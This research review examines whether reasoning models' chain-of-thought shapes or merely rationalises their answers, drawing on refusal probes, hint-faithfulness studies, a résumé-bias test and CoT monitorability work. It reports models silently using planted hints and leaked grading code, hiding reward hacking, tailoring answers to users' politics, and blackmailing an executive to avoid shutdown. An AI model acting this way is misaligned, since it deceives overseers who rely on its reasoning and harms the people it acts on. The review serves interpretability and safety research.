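Choices about tools seem to settle early too. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, made Qwen3 models answer after every sentence of their reasoning. Averaged across tasks, Qwen3-4B's answer changed on 32% of queries, and the model wrote about 760 more tokens after the last change. About half of the answers to multiple-choice questions never changed, and the choice almost never changed when the task was to pick one tool from a list.

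Deciding whether to use a tool at all is more like refusal, because it is also nearly a yes-or-no choice. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, predicted this choice from hidden states at the end of the prompt, with an AUROC above 0.90 for Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B on two benchmarks. As with refusal, the signal weakened once the reasoning began and returned by the end. The early prediction matched the late one more than 80% of the time.

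They then steered the models to test whether the signal influences the choice. At the strongest settings, steering reversed between 11% and 79% of choices, depending on the model, the benchmark and the direction, while a vector from an unrelated task reversed none. After a reversal, the reasoning often justified the new choice. In one case, a user asked Qwen3-4B to play a song, but the only available tool set the volume. The model normally explained that it couldn't play music, but under steering it reasoned that it should set the volume to 100.

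This experiment shows that reasoning text can follow a decision imposed from outside, but it also contains evidence that the text has an effect. Steering worked better on Qwen3-4B when the model reasoned than when it didn't. In one test, steering produced a tool call in 62% of cases with reasoning and 29% without. Esakkiraja and colleagues kept steering while the model wrote, so its effect may have built up through the reasoning.

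### Tasks on which the answer settles later

Logic problems are one exception, because a model's answer is harder to predict before it reasons. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested five chat models prompted to reason step by step. Before any reasoning, probes predicted the models' answers about anachronisms and social norms almost perfectly, with scores of 0.99 or higher. The probes scored between 0.69 and 0.88 on logical deduction, which was also the task where reasoning improved accuracy most.

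On harder problems, the answer often settles partway through the reasoning text. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (*Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, 2026) made models answer after each sentence of their reasoning on mathematics, logic and science problems, and looked for the sentence that raised the model's confidence most. In GPT-OSS-20B, the largest jump was typically 4.6 times as large as the second largest, so the answer tended to appear suddenly. The jump came after 13–23% of the text in Google's Gemma 4 26B and after 43–68% in GPT-OSS-20B. The timing varied more between models than between tasks.

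Scalena and colleagues kept only problems on which reasoning clearly helped, so these figures can't show how often a model commits before writing anything. Their evidence is about the text after the jump. They changed 20% of the numbers in GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning on competition mathematics. The answer stayed the same in 61% of runs when the changes came before the jump and in 95% when they came after it. With half of the numbers changed, the figures were 27% and 72%. Later text therefore had much less influence, but enough errors in it could still change the answer.

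Much of that later text looks like checking, in which the model often hedges or goes back over its answer without changing it. Boppana and colleagues found, however, that backtracking, reconsideration and sudden realisations were less than half as common per step in the texts where the probe was confident throughout, so they tend to appear when the answer is uncertain.

Agents can take longer still to settle. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) tracked agents choosing which way to move and found that their preferred move changed six times on average before it settled, typically around the middle of the reasoning. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) found that models doing multi-step arithmetic usually settled on the correct answer only near the end. The study didn't count an early correct answer as settled if the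 model later moved away from it. This happened often enough that the study warns against treating a readable answer as a settled one.

When a model makes a decision can depend on whether it reasons first. *Why2Speak* (2026) studied a model that decides whether to intervene or stay silent. With reasoning on, probes did little better than a classifier using only the words until near the end of the reasoning text, when their AUROC rose to 0.976. With reasoning off, probes could read the decision at the end of the prompt, with an AUROC of 0.997. A model that can decide immediately may therefore still leave the decision open while it reasons.

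How often reasoning changes a model's answer also varies with how the model was trained. *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers before and after reasoning, mostly on questions of common sense and informal analysis. Reasoning changed the answer in 24% of cases for models trained to reason with reinforcement learning, 25% for ordinary chat models and 65% for distilled models. Confidence in the final answer stayed nearly flat in many of the chat models' texts and often in those of Qwen3-32B, except on GPQA. In the distilled models it rose clearly, often with a jump near the end.

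This difference may explain part of the disagreement over refusal. Much of the evidence that the reasoning text determines whether a model refuses comes from models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, while Ri and colleagues used other models in their main tests.

### What proponents conclude

Ri and colleagues conclude that current models use their reasoning for safety decisions much less than people commonly assume. They consider an early decision acceptable in itself, since some requests are clear enough to settle at once, but they object that the reasoning then fails to correct mistakes. They report that existing safety training doesn't reliably change this. The few changes of stance that do influence the decision usually push it in the stated direction, so Ri and colleagues suggest that developers could train models to deliberate more.

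They leave open where in training the early signal comes from and whether much larger models behave the same way. It is also unclear what the signal represents. *What the model knows but does not say* (2026), a small study of medical models, translated internal signals into words. For 11 of the 14 unsafe requests that the model refused, signs of concern about safety appeared while it was still reading, but signs of refusal appeared that early for only 5. In six other cases, the same signs of concern appeared and the model then complied.

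Researchers studying other tasks limit their claims in similar ways. Boppana and colleagues conclude that early commitment depends on how hard the question is for the model. Scalena and colleagues point out that making a model respond early may push it to commit to an answer it would otherwise have kept considering. They add that text written after the model has settled on an answer could still affect its confidence or its later replies.

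## The case that the text shapes the answer without reporting its causes

Reasoning text can lead a model to an answer without including the reason the model wrote that text, such as the neighbourhood in the locked-car example.

People who hold this third view agree with the first view that a different text would often have led to a different answer, and with the second that the text is a poor record of what produced the answer. Most of their evidence comes from multiple-choice questions, where researchers can plant a cause in the prompt, confirm that it changed the answer, and check whether the text mentions it.

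### Planting a hint

Turpin and colleagues ran an early version of this test in 2023, before today's reasoning models existed. According to *The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, a critique of this research, they built sets of similar questions that differed in one biasing feature. The feature changed the answers, but none of the reasoning texts mentioned it. The features included answers attributed to an authority and worked examples whose answers followed a positional pattern (Young, 2026, *Lie to Me*).

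For *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (April 2025), Anthropic researchers gave two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, questions from MMLU and GPQA, with and without one of six kinds of hint. By Young's account, when the models switched to the hinted option, Claude acknowledged relying on the hint in its reasoning text 25% of the time, and R1 did so 39% of the time. The texts that left out the hint tended to be longer than the ones that included it, so the models weren't omitting it to save space.

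The same study tested reward hacking, in which a model earns reward by exploiting a flaw in how its work is scored. Reinforcement learning made the models use the hints more, but they acknowledged doing so less than 2% of the time. When the reward depends only on the answer, mentioning the hint doesn't increase it, so training can change what a model does without changing what it reports.

Young repeated the experiment on 12 open reasoning models, always hinting at a wrong answer. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases, and their reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. Individual models ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with no clear relationship to size. The kind of hint also mattered:

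| What the hint told the model | Switched answers whose reasoning acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|
| It had chosen this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor favours this option | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata lists this option as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this option | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% |

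The models acknowledged hints that involved rule-breaking more often than hints that involved social pressure. Even when they acknowledged a hint in their reasoning, they often left it out of the answer. In a rougher keyword count, GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in 93% of its reasoning texts and in none of its final answers.

### How far to trust the rates

DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints 39% of the time in Anthropic's study and 74.8% of the time in Young's. Young's hints were more explicit, the model may have been a different version, and the judges may have applied different standards. The choice of judge alone makes a large difference. Young's *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) classified the same 10,276 cases with three methods and got overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. It argues that faithfulness, measured this way, isn't an objective property of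 a model.

*Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, a replication run with an automated research system at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, also failed to reproduce Anthropic's figures for R1. R1 looked far more faithful than Anthropic had reported when Claude Opus 4.8 was the judge, but the result was close to Anthropic's when the older Claude 3 Opus was used instead.

In one of the transcripts on which the two judges disagreed, R1 had to choose the next step for a mentally competent 87-year-old patient who was refusing insulin. The prompt contained grading code that marked option B, seeking a court-appointed guardian, as correct. R1 wrote that it shouldn't rely on the code, returned to the code several times, and ended its reasoning by choosing option C, letting her refuse. It then answered B, with an ethical justification that never mentioned the code. Opus 4.8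 counted the reasoning as acknowledging the hint, but Claude 3 Opus didn't. Whichever judge is right, R1 apparently used the code after writing that it shouldn't.

All 30 models in the replication were more likely to acknowledge a hint they had followed when it was wrong than when it was right, by a median of 34 points. In some cases where a model seemed to follow a correct hint without acknowledging it, the model had reached the answer on its own, since a model that gets a question wrong once may get it right on a second try. Excluding every question that the model ever answered correctly without the hint left a median gap of 19 points. Young describes a similar result by Cornish and Rogers, who tested R1 on 445 logic puzzles. R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time.

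*Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* found that newer Claude models follow wrong hints less often than older ones but still follow them, although some of Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, had suggested that recent models no longer use such hints enough for the test to work. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models followed wrong hints relatively often and rarely mentioned them, but outsiders can read only a summary of their reasoning, which may leave things out.

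### Cues from users and from tools

An agent also reads emails, documents and search results, any of which could influence its answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested whether models report such influences less often when they come from a tool. They asked 15 open models for judgements on contested questions, such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees. Each prompt included material that revealed a preference, for example that the person was liberal or conservative. This material was worded identically whether it appeared in the user's message or in a tool's output.

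Among the answers that matched the user's preference, the researchers counted those whose reasoning text stated a decision to tailor the answer to it. This is a stricter test than looking for a mention of the preference, because a model can note that the user is conservative without writing that it will answer accordingly. All 15 models stated the decision less often when the material came from a tool than when it came from the user. The gap ranged from 8 percentage points in GLM 5.2 to 77 in OLMo 3.1-32B. Models also stated the decision less often when they had to infer the preference from raw material, such as an email thread, than when they read a summary. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed the gap between users and tools by at most 7 points.

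The material may not have influenced all of these answers. The prompts favoured each side of a question equally often, so a model unaffected by the material would still match it about half the time, and 43–58% of the answers matched. Gema and colleagues kept only the cases in which the model had taken no firm position without the material, which makes an influence more likely. But some of the reasoning texts may have left out the preference because it had no effect.

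### Contradictory answers without a hint

Planted hints are artificial, and models might report ordinary influences more reliably. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for unreported influences without planting hints. They wrote 4,834 pairs of questions that reverse the same comparison, such as "Did film A come out later than film B?" and "Did film B come out later than film A?", so that one answer must be yes and the other no.

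Gemini 2.5 Flash gave inconsistent answers to a pair of questions about a river in India and a salt flat in Argentina. When asked whether the river was south of the salt flat, it reasoned that India is in the northern hemisphere and answered no in 198 of 200 runs. When asked whether the salt flat was south of the river, it answered no in 126 of 200 runs. In the published example, it argued that "south of" means little for places on different continents. Either argument might seem plausible on its own, but the model can't have been applying one consistent standard.

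To count as unfaithful, a pair had to meet three conditions:

- The model's accuracy on the two versions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
- Its answers to all the questions of that type leaned towards yes or no by at least 5 points.
- The version it got wrong more often was the one whose correct answer went against that lean.

By this standard, GPT-4o-mini was unfaithful on 13.49% of pairs, the highest rate among the models tested. The rate was 0.37% for DeepSeek R1 and 0.04%, or two pairs, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short reasoning budget. These percentages count only strong, repeated contradictions on one kind of question, so they don't measure how often a reasoning text is misleading. They would also miss a bias that affected both versions of a question in a consistent way.

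Arcuschin and colleagues interpret the contradictions as post-hoc reasoning, in which the model leans towards yes or no and then finds an argument for that answer. In support, they report that probes of the model's hidden states could partly detect this leaning before the reasoning began. They also consider another explanation, that rewording a question changes which facts the model recalls.

The contradictions are also compatible with the text affecting the answer. Models sometimes gave the same film different release dates in the two versions. If a lean towards "no" makes a model write the wrong date, and the model then compares the dates correctly, the written date determines the answer, but the text doesn't reveal the lean. To find out whether this happens, researchers have to separate the text's effect from the effect of whatever influenced it.

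### Moving a hinted text into a prompt without the hint

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, did this with a reasoning model that DeepSeek had distilled into a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. They gave it MMLU questions with and without a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", always favouring a wrong option, and sampled 100 answers each way. They kept 40 questions on which the hint made the model at least 10 percentage points more likely to choose the hinted option. For each one, they picked a reasoning text that led to the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then took each text through these steps:

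1. Cut the text after its first sentence.
2. Place that sentence in the reasoning section of a new prompt, which has the same question but no hint.
3. Let the model finish its reasoning and answer, 100 times, and record how often it chooses the hinted option.
4. Repeat with the first two sentences, then the first three, and so on to the end.

The hint is absent from the new prompt, so it can affect the answer only through the words the model wrote while the hint was there. Yang and colleagues used the same logic when they turned off steering and kept the text the model had written under it.

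As the transplanted portion grew, the model chose the hinted option more often. The increase was usually gradual, with no single sentence causing most of it, and the model didn't immediately reject the transplanted text as flawed.

The rising curve alone doesn't prove that the hint biased the text. Macar and colleagues chose texts that ended in the hinted answer, and almost any text that ends in a given answer should make that answer more likely as more of the text is copied. A useful comparison would be texts that reached the same wrong answer without a hint. The evidence that the hint changed the reasoning is partly the higher rate of hinted answers and partly the wording. The word "Wait", which often marks where a model reconsiders, appeared 30% less often when the model had seen a hint.

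Macar and colleagues describe *nudged reasoning*, in which a hint slightly shifts each of the many small choices a model makes as it writes, such as which fact to recall and whether to double back. The resulting text is biased, but it may contain no sentence that is a lie. The bias would be very hard to spot in a single text, because a reader can't see where the model would otherwise have stopped to check. Macar and colleagues also point out that hints fail to change the answer more than 80% of the time, which would be odd if the model simply adopted the hinted answer and then made up an argument for it.

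An earlier post, *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning*, suggests two reasons why models don't mention the hint. Training might teach them to omit such information. More importantly, according to the post, sentences in a reasoning text mostly serve a purpose, and mentioning the hint may not help the model reach its answer. This could also explain why models acknowledge wrong hints more often than right ones, since a model may need to write about a hint to resolve a conflict with its own working.

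### Measuring the two routes

A hint can affect the answer directly, because the model can still read the prompt when it answers, or indirectly, by changing the reasoning text. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, measured both routes. Let $x$ be the plain question and $x_h$ the question with the hint, and let $c$ and $c_h$ be the texts that the model writes for each. If $p_h$ is the probability of the hinted answer, then

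$$\text{direct effect} = \mathbb{E}\,[\,p_h(x_h, c) - p_h(x, c)\,]$$

$$\text{indirect effect} = \mathbb{E}\,[\,p_h(x, c_h) - p_h(x, c)\,]$$

The direct effect is how much the answer changes when the hint is added but the original reasoning text is kept. The indirect effect is how much the answer changes when the hint is left out but the original text is replaced with text the model wrote after seeing the hint. The replacement texts never mention the hint.

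In three small chat models, a professor's suggestion had an indirect effect, through the reasoning text, on all three sets of questions, and this was often about as large as the direct effect. The direct effect was generally larger when the hint was an answer key in the question's metadata, while the indirect effect was generally larger when the hint was a pattern of black squares marking the right answers in worked examples. The relative importance of the text therefore depends on the hint, and a subtle pattern seems to work more through the reasoning than an explicit answer key does.

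However, if a text states its conclusion, swapping it in will pass on the answer even if the reasoning before it didn't produce that conclusion. The indirect effect therefore doesn't rule out post-hoc reasoning. The transplant experiment helps address this problem, because the hinted answer became more likely well before the end of the text.

There is also evidence that a hint makes the reasoning text matter less. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) counted the reasoning steps that affected a model's answer in 100 examples, with and without a hint. Adding the hint sharply reduced the count. The count fell even in the 37 examples where the model's original answer already agreed with the hint. It hardly changed in the 5 examples where the model resisted the hint, although five cases are too few to establish much. These results fit the view that the model decides before it reasons, since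 any one sentence is less likely to change an answer the model is already confident of. Where the text does influence the answer, the hint may still have shaped that text.

### Names on a résumé

Macar and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B whether to interview candidates for an IT job. The résumés differed only in the candidate's name, which suggested a Black or white man or woman. Models evaluating candidates almost never mention ethnicity or gender in their reasoning, even when changing the name changes their decisions.

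The researchers chose eight prompts on which the model's decision varied and generated 500 reasoning texts for each résumé and name. They then resampled once from every sentence, replaced names and pronouns with neutral words, and grouped similar sentences. They measured each group's effect as the average change in the chance of an interview after the model wrote a sentence from that group. Sentences describing the candidate as overqualified were among the most common of those that made rejection much more likely.

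The largest differences were between the Black female and white male names. Sentences that made an interview more likely tended to appear more often for the Black female name. This correlation of 0.25 was modest but unlikely to be due to chance. In a separate regression, the sentences that appeared in the text accounted for 77.5% of the name's effect on average, and the result was statistically significant for five of the eight résumés.

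That percentage may overstate how much the reasoning affects the decision. The regression accounts only for whether sentences appeared, so a sentence that states a decision can look as important as one that contributed to it. Resampling distinguishes the two. A sentence such as "Therefore, the answer is no" precedes a rejection 99% of the time but has almost no effect of its own, because the earlier text has already determined the decision.

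If the account is right, a rejected candidate could read the full reasoning and find a remark that they were overqualified. That remark would be a real cause of the rejection, but the candidate would have no way to know that the same résumé under another name would have been less likely to prompt it.

### A stated motive with little effect

Macar and colleagues also tested a reason that appears explicitly in models' reasoning. In their scenario, a model acts as Alex, an assistant that runs a company's email system. It reads that the company will wipe it at 5 p.m. and that Kyle, the executive in charge, is having an affair. Some models blackmail him, and their reasoning often includes sentences such as "My primary goal is survival."

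It would be natural to conclude that the model resorts to blackmail because it wants to survive. To see whether those sentences matter, the researchers took 20 texts that ended in blackmail from each of four reasoning models and resampled 100 times from each sentence. They sorted the responses into six categories, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail, and compared the distributions using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

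$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_a P(a)\,\log\frac{P(a)}{Q(a)}$$

Here $P(a)$ is the probability of outcome $a$ without the sentence, and $Q(a)$ is its probability with it. The divergence is 0 if removing the sentence changes nothing, and grows as the distributions differ more. With two outcomes and natural logarithms, a change from 50% to 53% gives about 0.002, and a change from 50% to 80% gives about 0.19.

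Deleting a sentence once isn't enough, because the model may write the same thing again a few lines later. The researchers therefore measured each sentence's *resilience*, the number of rounds of resampling its idea survived. They resampled from the sentence and searched the new text for the closest match in meaning. If the match was close enough, they resampled again from that point, repeating this until the idea no longer came back. They then calculated the KL divergence using only runs from which the idea had disappeared completely.

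Self-preservation sentences had the lowest resilience in all four models, lasting about one to four rounds. Removing them caused a divergence of only about 0.001 to 0.003, and inserting more of them barely changed the rate of blackmail. Sentences that laid out a plan, such as emailing Kyle to threaten him with exposure, had a larger effect. The simpler measure, which ignored repetition, had made all kinds of sentence look about equally important.

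It isn't surprising that the plan sentences matter, since a plan to threaten Kyle is already close to the threat itself. The self-preservation result is more informative, but it concerns the sentences and not necessarily the motive. The emails about the shutdown remain in the prompt, so a drive to avoid it could affect the model without appearing in the text. Macar and colleagues call the result a null finding and don't claim to have settled whether self-preservation influences the models. They do show that the self-preservation sentences, which a reader might take as the explanation, are among the least influential in the text.

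### Is leaving out a hint a fair test?

Critics of the hint experiments argue that an explanation can be incomplete without being false. Zaman and Srivastava point out that no short text could list everything that affected a model's answer. They argue that if a text omits a hint only because it is selective, sampling more texts should eventually produce one that mentions it. When the hint was a professor's suggestion, the chance that at least one of 16 texts from Gemma 3 4B mentioned it was close to 90%. When the hint was an answer key or black squares, extra samples made little difference in the small chat models, so selectivity doesn't explain those omissions well. Even when more samples would reveal a hint, someone monitoring a model normally reads only the text that preceded its action.

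*CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, objects that a text can be useful for monitoring even if it doesn't report every step. METR also found a flaw in an earlier Anthropic test, which treated a switch from a wrong answer to a correct, hinted one as proof that the model had used the hint. When METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet the same GPQA questions twice without any hint, the model corrected 16 of its 52 wrong answers on the second attempt. Anthropic's test would have counted those switches as unfaithful, although there was no hint to report.

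METR replaced the multiple-choice questions with difficult mathematics problems whose answers are whole numbers that are nearly impossible to guess. It kept problems that a model had failed in all ten attempts, added a clue to the answer, and instructed the model to use it, so a correct answer almost certainly came from the clue. METR then gave OpenAI's o3 the problem, the reasoning text and the answer, but not the prompt, and had it judge whether the model had solved the problem honestly. o3 caught 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and cleared 96.2% of those that didn't. Even when the clue was simple enough to need no reasoning, o3 caught about 99% of the runs that used it, although models often failed to mention such clues.

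Leaving a cause out of the reasoning doesn't always hide it. Reasoning that reaches the answer to a very hard problem without properly deriving it looks suspicious whether or not it mentions a clue. But METR's setup probably made detection easier than it would be in practice. The instructions to use the clue left odd traces in the reasoning, and the runs with and without clues used different problems and prompts.

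METR also limits its conclusion to complex behaviour, especially when the model needs the text to carry it out. *LLM CoTs remain monitorable* tested 11 models and likewise found that the models followed simple hints without acknowledging them, but rarely did so when the hints required computation. METR expects that simpler influences could leave no detectable trace in the text. Its examples are using protected characteristics to judge a résumé, flattering the user, and subtly changing behaviour during tests.

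Refusal is probably closer to those examples than to a mathematics problem. The models that Ri and colleagues tested usually reached the same verdict with or without reasoning, so a detail in the prompt could change that verdict without the model having to work anything out in writing. Honest reasoning about a borderline request can also end in either refusal or help, so a monitor would see no gap in the reasoning if such a detail had decided the outcome.

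## Whether an early signal of refusal leaves the text anything to decide

The first two views can both hold in the same model, although they seem to contradict each other. A probe may predict refusal from the first token of the reasoning even if the rest of the text affects whether the model refuses. The probe's score comes from comparing different prompts, while the evidence that the text matters comes from comparing different texts for the same prompt.

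### A probe that knows only the prompt

Suppose a model receives 100 prompts. It always refuses 35 and always answers another 35. On the remaining 30, the first sentence of its reasoning determines whether it refuses, and the model is as likely to write one that leads to refusal as one that leads to an answer.

Now suppose a probe knows each prompt's refusal rate (100%, 0% or 50%) but nothing about what the model goes on to write. If the model answers each prompt once, about 50 runs end in refusal, and 15 of those come from the coin-flip prompts. The same goes for the 50 that end in compliance. The probe correctly ranks every pair of a refusal and a compliance unless both come from coin-flip prompts, which it scores as a tie. Ties make up 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the pairs, and each counts as half:

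$$\text{AUROC} = 0.91 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.09 = 0.955$$

If the probe labels every coin-flip prompt a refusal, it correctly labels all of the refusals and 35 of the 50 compliances, for a balanced accuracy of 0.85. Both numbers are within the ranges that Ri and colleagues report for their first-token probe.

More generally, if a share $f$ of the prompts are coin flips and the rest divide evenly, this probe's AUROC is $1 - f^2/2$. So an AUROC of 0.97 is compatible with up to 24% of prompts being coin flips, and 0.90 with up to 45%. These are upper limits because a real probe also makes mistakes on prompts whose outcome never varies.

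A real probe at the end of the prompt could hardly predict the coin flips, because the model's hidden states there are the same in every run, so the probe has to give all runs of a prompt the same score. Ri and colleagues read the state one token later. In Qwen3-8B and Olmo-3-7B-Think, the first word did not help predict the outcome, as one would expect if these models nearly always open with the same word. In that case, the hidden state they read would also barely differ between runs.

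Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, makes the same argument about probes that predict whether a model will solve a mathematics problem. If $\lambda$ is the share of pairs in which both runs come from the same problem, then

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{pooled}} = \lambda\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{within}} + (1-\lambda)\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{between}}$$

With one run per problem, $\lambda$ is 0, and the score measures only how well the probe ranks problems. Ri and colleagues also trained and tested their probe on one run per prompt. Bulut reconstructed a published probe that reads the first few tokens of a solution. At the fourth token, it scored 0.849 across problems but 0.496, no better than guessing, among attempts at the same problem. An estimate of each problem's difficulty that ignored the text scored 0.873 on 192,000 solutions by DeepSeek-R1 models.

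Running each prompt several times doesn't solve the problem if researchers still pool the runs across questions. In *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026), 99% of the pairs came from different questions, and a measure of the model's certainty scored 0.799 when pooled but 0.583 within questions. Still, a signal can sometimes carry information about the individual attempt. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports a probe for correct answers that scored well above chance within questions, although below its overall score.

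### How many outcomes are really open

The example is possible, but for most models probably fewer than 30 prompts in 100 have even odds of refusal. Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering*, sampled ten responses per prompt from four open reasoning models and tested six behaviours, including refusal. On 23–88% of prompts, depending on the model and the behaviour, some responses showed the behaviour and others didn't. But a prompt counted even if only one of its ten responses differed from the rest, so many of these prompts lean strongly one way.

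*The Instability of Safety* (2025) varied the random seed and temperature for four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. It classed 6.7–12.0% of prompts as highly unstable. Even the most stable model, Gemma 3 12B, had a flip rate of 18.4%.

### What the first fifth of the text may have settled

Ri and colleagues also found that outcomes rarely changed once 20% of the reasoning text was fixed. To see what this leaves open, let $p$ be the refusal rate for a prompt and $q$ the refusal rate after a particular prefix. Then, averaging over the prefixes the model might write,

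$$p(1-p) = \mathbb{E}[\,q(1-q)\,] + \text{Var}(q)$$

The left side measures how uncertain the outcome is before the model writes anything. The first term on the right is the uncertainty that remains after the prefix, and the second is the uncertainty the prefix removes. Continuation variance is four times the remaining uncertainty, and it was below 0.2 in all four models.

In the example, four times the left side averages 0.30 across the 100 prompts, and the first sentence reduces this to 0. Continuation variance after 20% of the text would then be 0, even though the text had determined 30 outcomes. Ri and colleagues sampled eight reasoning texts per prompt, so comparing $q$ across those eight would show how much the first fifth of the text had determined.

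Ri and colleagues' comparison between reasoning and no reasoning has a similar weakness. A coin-flip prompt's majority label with reasoning would match its label without reasoning about half the time. So about 85 of the 100 prompts would keep their label, in the middle of the observed range of 70–97%.

Other results from Ri and colleagues suggest that the opening of the reasoning does matter. When they started the models' reasoning with the safety phrase from Jeung and colleagues, Olmo-3-7B-Think's compliance with harmful requests fell from 70.6% to 30.7%, and its refusal of benign ones rose from 21.2% to 49.1%. In GPT-OSS-20B, each rate moved by only about four points. Ri and colleagues see this as more evidence that models complete whatever prefix they have, without judging the request any better. That seems right, but it also means that for many requests, the prompt alone had not determined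 whether Olmo would refuse.

Since the researchers supplied the phrase, its effect doesn't show how often a model's own openings make such a difference. Kortukov and colleagues give an example with two openings that the distilled Llama model wrote itself. The model complied in seven of ten completions after a sentence beginning "Okay, so I need to" and in four of ten after one beginning "Alright, so I need to", a difference that could easily be chance.

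### Which prompts each study used

For their sentence-by-sentence analysis, Yamaguchi and colleagues kept only prompts whose scores had a standard deviation of at least 0.43 across all answers and at most 0.03 within each text. If a prompt has five texts and each leads to nearly the same score every time, a four-to-one split gives a standard deviation of about 0.40, which is too low, while a three-to-two split gives about 0.49. So the analysis covers prompts on which the model was close to evenly divided and the text almost fully determined the answer. The researchers sampled 32 such prompts for each of two models. The results show where in the text these outcomes settle, but not how common such prompts are.

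Ri and colleagues averaged the continuation variance over all their prompts. Prompts that a model always refuses or always answers contribute zero, so the average can be low even if a minority of prompts could go either way. Their harmful prompts were also mostly jailbreaks, while Yamaguchi and colleagues drew theirs from standard sets of harmful and borderline requests. For GPT-OSS-20B, Ri and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1.0 and Yamaguchi and colleagues at 0.6. A lower temperature makes unusual openings rarer, so more prompts will look settled.

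A model's reasoning text may affect its answer even when every run of a prompt ends the same way. A model might multiply two long numbers correctly every time and still need to write out the steps. Consistent outcomes therefore don't show that the model has effectively decided before it reasons, though Kortukov and colleagues treat them that way. Yang and colleagues used 100 prompts that their model normally refused. When they replaced its reasoning with text written under steering, it complied with 48% of them, so about half of these previously consistent refusals depended on the text.

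### A refusal signal that drops at the end

Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, found that in some models the early signal of refusal doesn't last until the answer, which suggests that it isn't a decision. They trained a probe on the last-layer hidden state at the final token of refusals of harmful requests and ordinary answers to harmless ones. They then applied the probe at every position from the start of the prompt to the end of the reasoning.

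In models that often complied with harmful requests, the refusal score rose, stayed high through most of the reasoning, and fell abruptly at the last few tokens, which are the fixed tokens that close the reasoning section. Before the drop, the score was about as high as in models with better safety training. Those models, including Phi-4-Reasoning, showed little or no drop.

The closing tokens are the same in every run, so the change must come from what the model retrieves from earlier positions. Attention heads do this retrieval. Their effects varied widely, and a few lowered the refusal score. When Yin and colleagues disabled 3% of the heads, the share of harmful outputs fell below 10%.

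This is evidence against treating the early signal as a settled decision to refuse. But the probe may have partly learned to detect harmful requests rather than refusal, because its two groups of training examples differed in whether the request was harmful as well as in whether the model refused. A high score in the middle of the text might then mean only that the model still represents the request as harmful. Another reason for caution is that the probes Kortukov and colleagues trained on final answers were poor at predicting behaviour from earlier parts of the reasoning.

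Yin and colleagues also cut the reasoning short and made the model answer. The drop became smaller and the model refused more often, so the extra reasoning contributed to compliance in these models. The decisive change may therefore appear at the switch from reasoning to answer but still depend on the text before it. Identifying which earlier words the suppressing heads draw on would test this directly.

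### Harmfulness, mismatch and refusal in GPT-OSS-120B

*A Case Study of How Intuition and Reasoning Interact in Language Models* offers a way to combine the two views. It identifies three separate directions in the hidden states of GPT-OSS-120B and steers along each:

| Direction | What it represents | Effect of steering |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | How harmful the request appears before any reasoning | Behaviour shifts smoothly, but strong steering damages the model's abilities |
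| Mismatch | Whether the reasoning text fits the prompt | One way, the model complies at once; the other way, it doubts itself and loops |
| Refusal | The usual contrast between refusing and complying | The model falls into endless deliberation |

The refusal direction separated refusals from compliances best but gave the least reliable control over them. A probe that reads this direction could therefore predict refusals very accurately even if the direction doesn't determine whether the model refuses.

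The study also replaced the model's reasoning with harmless text. For some harmful prompts, the model still refused after either this replacement or steering along the mismatch direction alone, but it complied after both. The study concludes that the mismatch direction controls whether the written reasoning can override the early signal of harmfulness.

On this account, the first-token probe could be detecting a real influence on refusal that later text can sometimes outweigh. However, harmless reasoning about a harmful request is off-policy, and a mismatch signal may react to that. The mechanism may have much less effect when a model writes text that fits the prompt.

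A small experiment in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) also suggests that later reasoning can change the outcome. Deliberation reversed GPT-OSS-20B's stance in 7 of 7 cases in one direction and 6 of 10 in the other, while a Llama model's stance was set early.

### An experiment that could settle the matter

A decisive test would choose prompts without regard to how the model responds and sample each one many times to find its refusal rate. This would show how many prompts can end in either refusal or compliance. For those prompts, resampling after every sentence would show where the outcome settles, and probes at the same positions would show whether the hidden states predict it. The probes should be scored only on pairs of runs from the same prompt, one that refused and one that complied. Both runs have the same hidden states at the end of the prompt, so the score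 there has to be 0.5, and any later rise reflects differences in the text.

If few prompts were open and the score jumped in the first sentence, Ri and colleagues would be right about most requests, and the text would determine the outcome of the rest almost immediately. If many prompts were open and the score rose gradually, the process would look much more like deliberation.

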